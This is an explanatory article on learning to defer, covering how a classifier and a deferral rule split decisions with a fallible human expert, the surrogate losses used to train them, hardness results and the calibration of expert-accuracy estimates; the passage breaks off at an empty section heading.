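# Learning to defer to fallible human experts

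## What is learning to defer, and why does the human's error rate matter?

Learning to defer is a family of machine-learning methods for dividing decisions between a model and a person. For each case, a learned rule either accepts the model's answer or passes the case to a human, whose answer is then final. The rule chooses using an estimate of how often the human is right on similar cases. Researchers have proposed the approach for medical diagnosis, content moderation, fraud detection and bail decisions, where skilled people still make mistakes.

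A hospital that wants to know whether a chest X-ray shows an enlarged heart can have a neural network or a radiologist read the image. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) tests its method on this task, among others, using a simulated radiologist and CheXpert, a public collection of more than 224,000 chest radiographs. In the paper's notation, *x* is the image, *y* is the true finding and *m* is the radiologist's answer. The **classifier** *h* takes *x* and returns a label. The **deferral rule** *r*, also called the rejector or the router, takes *x* and returns 0 to leave the case with the classifier or 1 to send it to the radiologist. The radiologist is called the **expert** because of this role, and can still be wrong. The cases with *r(x)* = 1 make up the **deferred set**, and the share of cases with *r(x)* = 0 is the **coverage**. *Human-AI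 Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) uses online fraud detection as its running example, where analysts have time to review perhaps 5% of purchases, so coverage is 95%.

An ordinary classifier learns from pairs of an image and its true finding. Learning to defer needs triples (*x*, *y*, *m*), which add the radiologist's answer *m* to the image *x* and the true finding *y*. Comparing *m* with *y* over many images shows on which kinds of image the radiologist tends to be wrong. Mozannar and Sontag's method needs only one answer per image, with no statement of confidence. The true label must come from a source other than the radiologist being studied, or the radiologist would appear to make no errors. In CheXpert, software extracts the training labels from radiology reports, and a consensus of three radiologists supplies the labels for a validation set of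 200 patients.

### The system loss

The training objective counts the mistakes of the whole arrangement. It records an error when the rule keeps a case and the classifier gets it wrong, and also when the rule defers a case and the expert gets it wrong:

$$L_{0\text{-}1}(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0]\;+\;\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\;\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]\,\big]$$

The symbol 𝟙[·] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and 𝔼 is the average over cases. In each case, at most one of the two terms is non-zero. **System accuracy**, the share of cases that end with a correct answer, is one minus this loss.

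This objective does not count the classifier's mistakes on deferred cases or the expert's mistakes on cases the expert never receives. The system can therefore be excellent even if the classifier does badly on a tenth of all images, provided the rule defers those images and the radiologist reads them well. Mozannar and Sontag also give a more general form, in which any loss functions can replace the two error indicators. One useful version adds a penalty *c(x)* for the radiologist's time whenever the system defers.

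### The rule that minimises it

The loss is an average over cases, and the deferral rule can choose separately for each *x*, so we only need to find the better choice at a fixed *x*.

Suppose the classifier answers. An X-ray rarely settles the finding completely, so write η_y(*x*) for the probability that the true label is *y* given the image. Answering *y* is wrong with probability 1 − η_y(*x*). The best the classifier can do is pick the most probable label, which leaves an error of 1 − max_y η_y(*x*). Now suppose the rule defers. The expert is wrong with probability 1 − P(*M* = *Y* | *X* = *x*), where P(*M* = *Y* | *X* = *x*) is the **expert accuracy** on images like this one. The smaller error wins, so the best rule is

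$$r^*(x)=1 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \max_y \eta_y(x)\;\le\;P(M=Y\mid X=x).$$

The rule is to defer when the classifier's highest class probability is no greater than the probability that the expert is right on *x*. At a tie, both choices give the same expected error. Mozannar and Sontag defer in that case, while *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict inequality, so the classifier decides.

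If each expert reading carries a charge *c(x)*, deferral is worthwhile only when the expert's advantage, meaning the expert's accuracy minus the classifier's top probability, is at least *c(x)*. A hospital whose radiologists can read only a fixed number of images can rank the images by this advantage and defer from the top of the list until the radiologists reach their limit. Mozannar and Sontag used a similar method to fix coverage in their X-ray tests, sorting the images by the gap between the model's deferral score and its highest class score.

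### Three X-rays

The rule compares two numbers, so a low value for one is not enough to decide whether to defer. The table gives the expected errors per hundred images for three kinds of X-ray, each with a yes-or-no finding.

| Classifier's top probability | Expert accuracy | Errors if the classifier answers | Errors if the expert answers | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 30 | 40 | predict |
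| 0.70 | 0.85 | 30 | 15 | defer |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 45 | 50 | predict |

In the last row, deferring to the doctor adds five errors per hundred images, even though the model's top probability is only 0.55. The doctor is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, which is no better than chance. Neither choice is good, and the hospital may well want another test for such patients, but the loss as written has no such option.

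An older approach, called abstention or learning with rejection, lets a classifier decline to answer for a fixed penalty *c*, so it answers only when its top probability is at least 1 − *c*. The human's error rate does not affect this decision. With *c* = 0.35, the classifier would answer both kinds of image at 0.70 and defer on the kind at 0.55. On a hundred images of each kind, that makes 110 errors, compared with 105 if the classifier answered everything and 90 under the optimal rule. No value of *c* gives fewer than 105 errors, because a confidence threshold treats the two kinds at 0.70 alike, and only one of them should go to the expert. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proved in *Predict Responsibly* that abstention is a special case of learning to defer. If the expert's loss is the same constant on every case, the two approaches have the same objective once the penalty for each deferral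 is adjusted by that constant.

Mozannar and Sontag's chest X-ray tests agree with that result. Their simulated radiologist had separate accuracies for images with and without support devices, such as tubes. A baseline that modelled the radiologist beat one that used only the classifier's confidence in every setting except when both accuracies were 0.7, where the two baselines performed the same.

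These comparisons all count every error equally. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) allow for a planner who considers a machine's mistake worse than a doctor's and so multiplies the machine's errors by a factor λ. With λ = 2, an image with a classifier at 0.70 and an expert at 0.60 goes to the expert, since the classifier's 30 errors per 100 cases now count as 60, more than the expert's 40. Even a large λ need not rule out automation. In their data on eye disease, ranking the images by predicted human error minus predicted model error identified a group, 44% of the images, on which the model made no errors, so no value of λ changes the decision to automate those.

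### When the expert is worse than the system assumes

The discussion so far assumes that the expert's accuracy is known. In the earlier example, the classifier's accuracy is 0.70 and the expert's is estimated at 0.85. If the expert's true accuracy on these images is 0.60, the rule still defers because it uses the estimate. Over 2,000 such X-rays, the hospital would expect 300 errors but get 800, while the classifier alone would make 600.

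Let *p* be the classifier's true accuracy on some kind of case and *a* the expert's. A mistaken deferral lowers expected accuracy by *p* − *a*, and a mistaken refusal to defer lowers it by *a* − *p*. Even a large error in the estimate of *a* does no harm if the estimate is still on the correct side of *p*. For example, an expert believed to be at 0.85 but really at 0.72 should still get the images on which the classifier is at 0.70, although deferring prevents only 2 errors per hundred instead of the expected 15. The estimate is most likely to fall on the wrong side of *p* when *a* and *p* are close, but the resulting mistakes then do the least harm. The most harmful mistakes come from estimates that are far off, such as 0.85 for an expert who is really at 0.60.

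An expert's average accuracy is easy to estimate but can be misleading for individual cases. One of Mozannar and Sontag's simulated radiologists was always right on images with support devices and right 70% of the time on the rest. If half the images showed devices, that radiologist's overall accuracy would be 85%. A rule that used this figure would defer an image without devices on which the classifier had an 80% chance of being right. On images like that one, the radiologist would make 30 errors per hundred and the classifier 20. The estimate can also become outdated if the expert's accuracy changes once the system starts choosing which cases the expert sees.

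### What the expert knows and the model does not

The term max_y η_y(*x*) is the accuracy of the best possible classifier on *x*, so a person can exceed it only by having information beyond *x*. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the human's advantage to such further information *z*, which the model never receives, such as an earlier scan, the patient's history, or something the patient mentioned in the consulting room. An expert can also outperform a real classifier that falls short of the best possible one because it is too simple or was trained on too little data. More training images can bring a classifier closer to the best possible one, but they cannot provide *z*.

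The deferral rule is limited because, like the classifier, it takes only *x* as input. Suppose the classifier is right on 80% of X-rays of a certain appearance. For half of these patients, the radiologist has an earlier scan to compare and is right 95% of the time; for the others, the radiologist is right 55% of the time. The rule can't distinguish the two halves, so it uses the radiologist's average accuracy of 75%, keeps every case, and the system makes 20 errors per hundred. If the classifier is equally good on both halves, a rule that also used whether an earlier scan exists would defer the patients who have one and reduce the errors to 12.5 per hundred. Nalisnick and colleagues prove more generally that a rule that takes only *x* matches one that also takes *z* only if, for each *x*, the expert's accuracy stays on one side of the classifier's top probability whatever the value of *z*.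 In the hospital example, a simple partial remedy is to include whether an earlier scan exists in the rule's input, even if the scan itself can't be included.

### Origins

Work on machines that decline to answer goes back to C. K. Chow, who studied the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1957 and 1970, and *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) traces the present field to those papers. Madras and colleagues named learning to defer and accounted for mistakes by the person who receives the deferred cases. Their example is a melanoma detector that does poorly on melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer.

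Real decision records were hard to get, so the researchers trained a second classifier to stand in for the human and gave it information the model lacked. One test used COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants, to predict reoffending. To imitate an inconsistent judge, they flipped the stand-in's answers with 30% probability for defendants below the average age. This judge was less accurate overall than the model, yet the best learned combination of the two was more accurate than either. Compared with rejection learning, it also deferred more often on older defendants, for whom the judge was reliable, and less often on younger ones. The test was favorable because the model's inputs included age, which allowed it to learn where the judge was unreliable, whereas a real judge's errors may be unrelated to any of the model's inputs.

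Raghu and colleagues studied real doctors, who judged from photographs of the eye whether patients needed a specialist for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from high blood sugar. Each test image had grades from several doctors and a final grade that doctors had reached by discussion, so the researchers could measure the doctors' error rate on each image. The doctors erred on roughly 5.5% of cases and the model, answering everything, on 4%. The best division of the images between them lowered the error to roughly 3.5%, even though the doctors were less error-prone than the model on only about 5% of the images. Part of that gain came from using the time automation freed to have doctors give extra grades on the remaining images. Dividing the images by the true difference in error rates worked much better than dividing them by a predicted difference, so the researchers suggested that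 better prediction of who will err might be worth more than further small gains in diagnostic accuracy.

Mozannar and Sontag then expressed the problem using the loss and rule above, for any number of classes, and gave a training method with a guarantee. Work from 2026, such as that of Nalisnick and colleagues, still starts from this rule.

### Two terms for what follows

The rule compares two probabilities, so both must be **calibrated**, meaning that they match observed frequencies. For example, a calibrated classifier is right on 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8. An overconfident classifier keeps cases it should defer. If it reports 0.90 where its true accuracy is 0.75 and the expert's is 0.85, it keeps the case, and the system makes ten extra errors per hundred such cases. Raghu and colleagues ran into this problem. They found their network's raw outputs unusable as error probabilities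 and built a correction from the order in which the network ranked the images.

Calibration alone is a weak guarantee because it is always relative to some grouping of the cases. If a radiologist is right on 85% of X-rays overall, an estimator that returned 0.85 for every X-ray would be perfectly calibrated, but a deferral rule using it would still send the radiologist the wrong images. Nalisnick and colleagues show that a deferral rule with a calibrated estimate reaches the lowest possible error only if the grouping is fine enough to separate the cases where the expert is better from those where the classifier is better.

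Neural networks learn by making small changes to their weights in whichever direction lowers the loss. The error count can't supply that direction, because a tiny change to one weight usually changes no answers and so leaves the count the same. Researchers therefore train on a **surrogate loss**, a smooth function that stands in for the error count. However, minimising the surrogate may not minimise the error count. A surrogate has **consistency** if minimising it over all possible functions also yields the best possible deferral decisions. Mozannar and Sontag proved this for a version of cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, that treats deferral as one more class.

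## How is a model trained to predict or defer?

Training must produce both a classifier and a rule for which cases go to the expert. The system loss counts a classifier's mistake only if the rule keeps the case, so the best classifier depends on the rule and the best rule depends on the classifier. The loss also changes in jumps, so gradient training cannot minimise it directly. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, proved that finding the best pair is intractable in the worst case, even when the classifier and the rule are both linear. Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, and most of the theory of learning to defer concerns which surrogate to choose.

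### Deferral as one more class

Mozannar and Sontag start from cost-sensitive learning, a form of classification in which each possible answer has its own loss. For a task with *K* labels, the model chooses among *K* + 1 options, which are the labels and a deferral option, written ⊥. On a training case (*x*, *y*, *m*), the true label has loss 0 and every wrong label has loss 1. Deferral has loss 0 if the expert's answer *m* equals *y*, and 1 otherwise. The loss of the chosen option is then the system loss on that case, so a single function that picks among the *K* + 1 options can replace the separate classifier and deferral rule.

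The model gives each option a score, *g*₁(*x*) to *g*_K(*x*) for the labels and *g*_⊥(*x*) for deferral. In use, the system takes the option with the highest score. During training, the softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one:

$$p_i(x)=\frac{\exp(g_i(x))}{\sum_{j}\exp(g_j(x))}$$

The cost-sensitive surrogate weights the logarithm of each share by how much cheaper that option is than the dearest one:

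$$-\sum_{i}\big(\max_j c(j)-c(i)\big)\log p_i(x)$$

Some wrong label always exists, so the dearest option costs 1. The true label gets weight 1 and the wrong labels get 0. Deferral gets weight 1 when the expert is right and 0 when the expert is wrong. What remains is the cross-entropy surrogate:

$$L_{CE}=-\log p_y(x)\;-\;\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log p_\perp(x)$$

If the expert is wrong, the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on the true label. If the expert is right, the loss falls when either the true label or deferral gets a larger share, but a larger share for one leaves less for the other because the shares add up to one. An existing network needs only one more output and a different loss function. Mozannar and Sontag also tried a separate network for the deferral score on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour pictures of ten kinds of object, and saw identical results.

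### Why its minimum gives the right decisions

Take a hundred X-rays that look alike to the model, with three possible findings. Fifty patients have the first finding, thirty the second and twenty the third, and the radiologist is right on sixty. Writing *a* for the expert accuracy P(*M* = *Y* | *X* = *x*), the average loss on such images is

$$-\sum_{y}\eta_y(x)\log p_y(x)\;-\;a\,\log p_\perp(x)$$

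The weights in this sum add up to 1 + *a*. The derivative with respect to the score of any option is (1 + *a*) times its share, minus its weight. Setting every derivative to zero gives

$$p_y^*(x)=\frac{\eta_y(x)}{1+a},\qquad p_\perp^*(x)=\frac{a}{1+a}$$

The loss is convex in the scores, meaning that it has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck, so this point is the minimum. In the example, 1 + *a* is 1.6:

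| Option | Weight | Share at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| First finding | 0.5 | 0.3125 |
| Second finding | 0.3 | 0.1875 |
| Third finding | 0.2 | 0.125 |
| Defer | 0.6 | 0.375 |

Deferral has the largest share, so the radiologist reads the images and makes 40 errors per hundred, compared with 50 for the classifier. If the radiologist were right only 45% of the time, the divisor would be 1.45. The first finding would then get 0.345 and deferral 0.310, so the classifier would answer.

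All the shares have the same divisor, so they are in the same order as the probabilities. The top label is therefore the most probable one, and the model defers exactly when *a* is at least max_y η_y(*x*), which is the optimal rule. This proves consistency. The proof assumes the model can be any function, because it chooses the scores at each *x* separately. The deferral share of 0.375 differs from the expert's accuracy of 0.6, and recovering that accuracy from a trained network takes more care than just applying the formula.

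Mozannar and Sontag also offer a variant that multiplies the true-label term by a number α when the expert is right. A value below 1 puts more emphasis on cases the expert gets wrong, but the loss is consistent only at α = 1. Suppose α = 0.5 and the radiologist is right 45% of the time whatever the finding. The first finding's weight drops from 0.5 to 0.5 × (0.55 + 0.5 × 0.45), or 0.3875. The weight on deferral stays at 0.45, so the model defers, which leads to five more errors per hundred images than predicting the first finding.

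In their CIFAR-10 tests, however, the inconsistent variant (α = 0.5) gave higher system accuracy than the consistent one (α = 1). The simulated expert was always right on the first *k* of the ten classes and guessed on the others. The inconsistent variant did better for every *k* from 1 to 9, by 1.3 points at *k* = 9. This may not carry over to real people, because an expert who never errs on some classes is an easy case for a loss that leans towards deferral. It does show that a loss proven consistent at its ideal minimum can still train a worse network than an inconsistent loss.

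### The mixture-of-experts loss

Madras and colleagues had trained their systems with a more literal softening of the system loss. The model outputs a probability *s* of deferring, and the loss averages the classifier's loss and the expert's loss with weights 1 − *s* and *s*. Mozannar and Sontag extended it to many classes, with *q*_y as the classifier's probability for the true label:

$$L_{mix}=(1-s)\,\big(-\log q_y(x)\big)+s\,\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]$$

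This loss is inconsistent because it penalizes the expert by 1 per error but the classifier by a logarithm. At the minimum, the classifier's probabilities equal the true ones, η_y, and its average penalty is the entropy of the label, −Σ η_y log η_y. The loss is then lowest when the system defers wherever this entropy is at least the expert's error rate. The correct rule compares the expert's error rate with the classifier's error rate, 1 − max_y η_y.

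With natural logarithms, entropy is never smaller than the classifier's error rate, so the minimiser's only mistakes are to defer too often. If the classifier is right 90% of the time on a two-way question, the entropy is 0.33, so the minimiser would defer to an expert who errs 30% of the time, tripling the errors. With the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.03. Since no error rate can exceed 1, the minimiser would defer even to an expert who was always wrong.

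In the CIFAR-10 tests the system had the opposite problem. When the expert had mastered fewer than 8 classes (*k* < 8), the trained system almost never deferred, and its accuracy stayed at 90.40% whatever the exact number. The cross-entropy surrogate reached 96.49% at *k* = 7. Mozannar and Sontag list this failure under inconsistency, but the mechanism they describe is memorisation. Their implementation put the expert's loss on the same logarithmic scale as the classifier's, at roughly 0 for a right answer and 2.3 for a wrong one. Over 200 passes through the data, the network memorised its training images and its own loss went to zero. The expert's loss did not change, so keeping every case appeared to add no loss. At *k* = 8 and 9 the system did defer about halfway through training, but had stopped by the end. Mozannar and Sontag suggest training the classifier and the deferral rule on different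 data.

Memorisation affects the cross-entropy surrogate less severely. On a training image that the expert gets right, the loss −log *p*_y − log *p*_⊥ is lowest when *p*_y and *p*_⊥ are both one half, so the target for deferral stays at one half however well the network has learned the label.

### A yes-or-no question for each output

A softmax ties all the scores together. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, cut those ties by turning the task into *K* + 1 separate yes-or-no questions. For each label the question is whether it is the true one, and for deferral it is whether the expert is right. With the logistic loss φ(*t*) = log(1 + e^(−*t*)), their surrogate is

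$$L_{OvA}=\phi(g_y)+\sum_{y'\neq y}\phi(-g_{y'})+\begin{cases}\phi(g_\perp)&\text{if } m=y\\ \phi(-g_\perp)&\text{if } m\neq y\end{cases}$$

The system still takes the option with the highest score. Consistency is easy to check for the logistic loss. Each score appears in its own term, and if the answer to a question is yes with probability *p*, the average loss *p* φ(*g*) + (1 − *p*) φ(−*g*) is lowest when 1/(1 + e^(−*g*)) equals *p*. This function rises with *g*, so the option with the highest score is also the one with the highest probability, and the system defers exactly when the optimal rule does. In the X-ray example the outputs are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, and they are not divided by a common number.

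Verma and Nalisnick's proof covers a wider class of losses, the strictly proper ones, whose minimum gives the true probability of a yes. It uses error-correcting output codes, which split a many-class problem into two-way problems. A matrix with one row per label and one column per output gives the correct answer to each two-way problem. For this loss, the entries are +1 on the diagonal, +1 in the deferral column in the row that matches the expert's answer, and −1 elsewhere.

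A drawback of the separation is that a trained network's label probabilities need not add up to one. The researchers also warn that one-vs-all classifiers might do worse when data are scarce or some classes are very rare. In their tests on hate speech, galaxy pictures and skin lesions, all with simulated experts, the one-vs-all loss was at least competitive with the softmax version on system accuracy.

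### When no model in the family can follow the proof

Both consistency proofs assume that the best scores can be chosen separately at each *x*. A linear model cannot do that, because changing its weights to improve the scores at one *x* also changes the scores elsewhere. It has to compromise, and the compromise with the lowest surrogate loss may not make the fewest errors. Mozannar and Sontag cite an older result that, in binary classification, a linear boundary learned with a convex surrogate can have arbitrarily high error if even the best linear boundary makes some errors.

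Linear models matter here because deferral is often trained by keeping a large pretrained network fixed and retraining only its last layer, which is linear. This requires less training data, which is expensive to collect because each case needs both a true label and a human answer.

Mozannar and colleagues built a test in which a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule can together make no errors. One random boundary separates the cases to keep from the cases to defer, and another separates the two labels among the kept cases. Each deferred case gets one of the two labels with equal probability, and the simulated human always knows which. Training with the cross-entropy or one-vs-all loss did not find the error-free solution.

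The cause is in the cross-entropy formula. Suppose the expert is right and the model rightly puts a share of 0.98 on deferral, leaving 0.01 for each of the two labels. The deferral term is tiny, but the label term is −log 0.01, so the total loss is 6.7 with base-2 logarithms. The loss is large because the model gives the correct label a low share, even though it defers the case and doesn't need to predict the label. These large losses make the coin-flip cases affect the same weights that should separate the labels in the cases the model keeps.

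Realizable consistency rules out this failure. If some classifier and deferral rule in the chosen family make no system errors, minimising a surrogate with this property within the family yields a pair that also makes none. The cross-entropy and one-vs-all losses lack this property, but the mixture-of-experts loss has it for families closed under scaling, where multiplying every score by the same number gives another member of the family. Linear models and many neural networks form such families.

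### Why the linear problem is hard

Without deferral, linear programming can find a linear boundary that makes no errors, if one exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Mozannar and colleagues proved that with deferral, even when a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule with zero system error exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can be relied on to find a pair with error below 1/2 − ε, for any small constant ε, unless NP = RP. Coin flipping has an error of 1/2 on a two-way question. If NP = RP were true, fast randomised algorithms would exist for a vast range of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

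The proof turns a known hard problem into a deferral problem. Suppose a point has label 1 if it lies on the positive side of both of two boundaries, and label 0 otherwise. Khot and Saket showed in 2011 that learning such a pair of boundaries from examples is hard, even to an accuracy slightly above chance. Suppose also that the human always answers 0. A rule can then defer every point on the negative side of the second boundary, where the human is always right, and classify the rest correctly using the first boundary alone. A fast algorithm for deferral would therefore also solve the hard problem of finding the two boundaries.

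The theorem is a worst-case result. It makes no assumption about how the data are distributed and requires the answer to be a pair of linear functions, so it does not show that the problem is hard on hospital data. It does imply that any surrogate loss guaranteed to find the zero-error pair must be non-convex, because convex losses over linear models can be minimised efficiently.

### Solving it exactly

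For data sets of moderate size, brute computation is an option. Mozannar and colleagues wrote the system's training error as a mixed-integer linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial solvers handle fairly large problems of this kind. For training case *i*, let *t*_i be 1 if the classifier errs and *r*_i be 1 if the rule defers. The classifier's contribution to the error is (1 − *r*_i) *t*_i, a product of two unknowns, which a linear program does not allow. Because both variables are 0 or 1, the product equals max(0, *t*_i − *r*_i), and a new variable φ_i, which must be at least 0 and at least *t*_i − *r*_i, can stand in for it:

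$$\text{minimise}\;\sum_i \phi_i + r_i\,\mathbb{1}[m_i\neq y_i]$$

Further constraints make *r*_i equal 1 exactly when case *i* falls on the deferral side of the linear rule, and *t*_i equal 1 exactly when the classifier is wrong on case *i*. These constraints require a small gap between every training case and each boundary. With *n* cases the program has 2*n* whole-number variables, so solving time becomes a problem on large data sets.

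The program minimises the actual number of errors, even when no pair of classifier and deferral rule makes zero errors. It can also include constraints that are awkward to impose with a surrogate loss. One linear constraint limits the share of deferred cases, and another equalises the system's error rate across two demographic groups.

### A loss without the unneeded charge

For larger data and nonlinear models, Mozannar and colleagues designed a new surrogate. Imagine that during training the system picks its option at random according to the softmax shares. It ends up right if it picks the true label, or if it defers and the expert is right, so its chance of being right is *p*_y + 𝟙[*m* = *y*] *p*_⊥. The loss is the negative logarithm of that chance, doubled:

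$$L_{RS}=-2\log\big(p_y(x)+\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,p_\perp(x)\big)$$

When the expert is wrong, the loss is again ordinary cross-entropy, apart from the factor of 2. When the expert is right, only the sum of the two shares matters, so the model can divide it between the true label and deferral in any way. In the case above, with 0.98 on deferral and 0.01 on the true label, the loss is 0.03 instead of 6.7. This formula takes the logarithm of a sum, whereas the loss of Madras and colleagues adds up separately weighted losses, which introduces the mismatch of units.

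Mozannar and colleagues proved that the new loss is realizable-consistent for model families closed under scaling. They left open whether it is also consistent in the ordinary sense, and whether any loss has both properties. The loss is not convex, as the hardness theorem implies, but in their experiments gradient descent still reached zero training error on data where a linear predictor and deferral rule can achieve zero error.

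A classifier trained this way may be very inaccurate on cases that are likely to be deferred. The researchers therefore mix in ordinary cross-entropy loss for the classifier, with a weight tuned on held-out data, but the realizable guarantee no longer holds for the mixed loss. The accuracies below come from their experiments with this mixed loss and the older losses. The CIFAR-10 experiments use a simulated expert who is always correct on five classes.

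| Loss | Consistent | Realizable-consistent | Convex | Accuracy, zero-error linear data | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | yes | no | yes | 89.1% | 78.5% |
| One-vs-all (logistic) | yes | no | yes | 91.8% | 78.6% |
| Mixture of experts | no | yes | no | 99.2% | 55.0% |
| New surrogate, mixed version | pure form: open in 2023 | pure form: yes | no | 97.9% | 79.5% |

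The mixture-of-experts loss did best where a perfect linear solution existed and worst on the images. Its result on the linear data is what one would expect from the theory, but it seems at odds with the researchers' remark about a similar experiment that only the integer program and the new loss came near zero error.

### Both properties at once

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, answered the open question by rewriting the system loss before softening it. Let *c* be the cost of deferring, which is 1 if the expert is wrong and 0 if right. The system loss then equals

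$$c\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{choice}\neq y]\;+\;(1-c)\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{choice}\neq y\text{ and choice}\neq\perp]$$

Predicting the true label is always correct, while deferring is correct only when the expert is right. The surrogate replaces the error indicator with Ψ(*p*_y) when the expert is wrong and with Ψ(*p*_y + *p*_⊥) when the expert is right, where Ψ is a function that falls to zero as its argument approaches one.

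The proof of realizable consistency first shows that a surrogate loss of zero means the system makes no errors. If the expert is right but the system answers with a wrong label, that label has the largest share, so the true label and deferral together hold at most two thirds. If the expert is wrong and the system errs, the true label holds at most one half. In both cases the surrogate loss is at least Ψ(2/3). The proof then shows that the minimum surrogate loss is zero. When all the scores of a zero-error model from the family are multiplied by a growing number, the combined share of the correct options approaches one and the surrogate loss approaches zero. Any model that attains the minimum therefore makes no errors.

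With Ψ(*t*) = −log *t*, the formula is the 2023 loss of Mozannar and colleagues without the factor of 2. Mao and colleagues proved that this loss is also consistent, so it has both properties. In the X-ray example, if the radiologist's accuracy is 0.6 for all three findings, the minimum lies at shares of about 0.34, 0.18 and 0.11 for the labels and 0.37 for deferral, so the system defers, as consistency requires.

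This result holds when the cost of deferral is the expert's error. A hospital that also counts the radiologist's time as a cost needs a different choice, Ψ(*t*) = 1 − *t*, for which the proofs cover any cost between 0 and 1. When the cost is only the expert's error, the loss with this Ψ equals 1 − *p*_y − 𝟙[*m* = *y*] *p*_⊥, which is the probability of a system error if the model picks each option with probability equal to its share.

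### What the guarantees promise with finite data

Consistency concerns the minimum of the average loss over all possible functions and the whole population of cases. It doesn't guarantee good results in practice, where a particular network is trained on a limited sample and the optimiser may stop before the minimum. Mozannar and Sontag compared their loss with a method that trains one network on the labels and another on the expert's correctness, then defers if the second is more confident. Both methods are consistent, but theirs was much more accurate when data were short. With 2,000 training images and an expert who was perfect on five classes, their loss reached 70.12% system accuracy and the two-network method 62.33%. With all 50,000 images, the figures were 93.4% and 92.52%.

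The proofs by Mao and colleagues also show how fast the system's error shrinks as the surrogate loss falls. For Ψ(*t*) = −log *t*, and over all functions, the error exceeds the best possible by at most √(2*u*), where *u* is the amount by which the surrogate loss exceeds its minimum. To guarantee an error within one percentage point of the best possible, *u* must be at most 0.00005. For Ψ(*t*) = 1 − *t* with ten classes, the bound is 11*u*, so a *u* of 0.0009 is enough. In practice *u* is unknown, since nobody can compute the population minimum.

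For a limited family, the bound also includes terms called minimizability gaps. Each gap is the difference between the lowest loss the family can reach and the loss it could reach if it could choose the best scores separately at every *x*. In ordinary classification, these gaps vanish when a zero-error model exists, so a bound of this kind then implies realizable consistency. Under deferral the gaps may remain, so the cross-entropy surrogate can have such a bound and still fail to find a perfect linear pair.

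The guarantee of realizable consistency no longer applies once the best pair in the family makes a single error in the population, and with fallible experts and noisy labels it nearly always will. Mozannar and colleagues also tested this situation, using 1,000 cases and a best achievable error of about 7.5%. The integer program had an error of 11.2%, the new surrogate 17.8%, and the cross-entropy surrogate, the best of the older methods, 21.4%. The new surrogate therefore still beat the older methods outside the conditions of its theorem, but it was far from the optimum.

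The integer program comes with a bound on its error for new cases, but at this scale the bound is too loose to be useful. With 30 features, 1,000 cases, an expert who errs on 20% of them and limits of 1 on the size of the weights, the bound at 95% confidence allows the true error to exceed the training error by about 12, even though an error rate cannot exceed 1.

On real data the choice of loss has mattered less. Mao and colleagues compared six surrogates on hate speech, on criminal defendants' records and on CIFAR-10H, a version of the picture task with real human answers. Within each data set, the best and worst average accuracies were less than one percentage point apart, and most differences were no larger than the variation between runs. Coverage varied much more. On CIFAR-10H, the model trained with the cross-entropy surrogate labelled 64% of the pictures itself, and accuracy was 96.3%.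 With the Ψ(*t*) = 1 − *t* loss, the model labelled 77% itself, and accuracy was 96.6%. The second loss therefore left people with over a third fewer pictures to label, at almost the same accuracy.

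## How well does the trained model estimate the human's accuracy?

A trained system can make every deferral decision correctly and still give a wrong estimate of the expert's accuracy, because each decision depends only on whether the estimate is above or below the classifier's accuracy. Systems trained with the cross-entropy surrogate often misestimate the expert's accuracy, and some of their estimates exceed 100%. These errors may not affect system accuracy, but they cause problems when a hospital uses the estimates themselves, for instance to ration its radiologists' time.

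### From the deferral share to an estimate

At the minimum of the cross-entropy surrogate, the deferral share *s* equals *a*/(1 + *a*), where *a* is the expert's accuracy on such cases. Solving for *a* gives the estimate

$$\hat a(x)=\frac{s(x)}{1-s(x)}$$

For the X-rays with three possible findings, *s* was 0.375, so *s*/(1 − *s*) is 0.375/0.625 = 0.6, the radiologist's true accuracy. Dividing the label shares by 1 − *s* also recovers the label probabilities.

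At the minimum, *s* is at most one half because accuracy can't exceed 1. But the softmax can give deferral a larger share, and Verma and Nalisnick point out that any fitted share above one half gives an accuracy estimate above 1. Suppose a trained network gives these X-rays shares of 0.225, 0.135 and 0.09 for the findings and 0.55 for deferral. The label probabilities come out as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which are all correct, and the system is right to defer. But the estimate of the radiologist's accuracy is 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, which can't be a probability.

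The conversion also magnifies smaller errors in *s*. An error of 0.02 moves the estimate by about 5 percentage points if the true accuracy is 0.6, and by about 8 if *s* is near one half.

When deferral's share is above one half, a gradient step on any training case lowers the deferral score, whether the expert was right or wrong. The network can still give deferral more than half on new images. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the overconfidence of deep networks. Verma and Nalisnick suspect that training settles on solutions that defer well without minimising the loss. Their example is an expert who is always right, paired with a classifier that can only guess between two labels. The loss is lowest with 1/4 on each label and 1/2 on deferral, though one might expect nearly everything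 on deferral.

### How large the errors are

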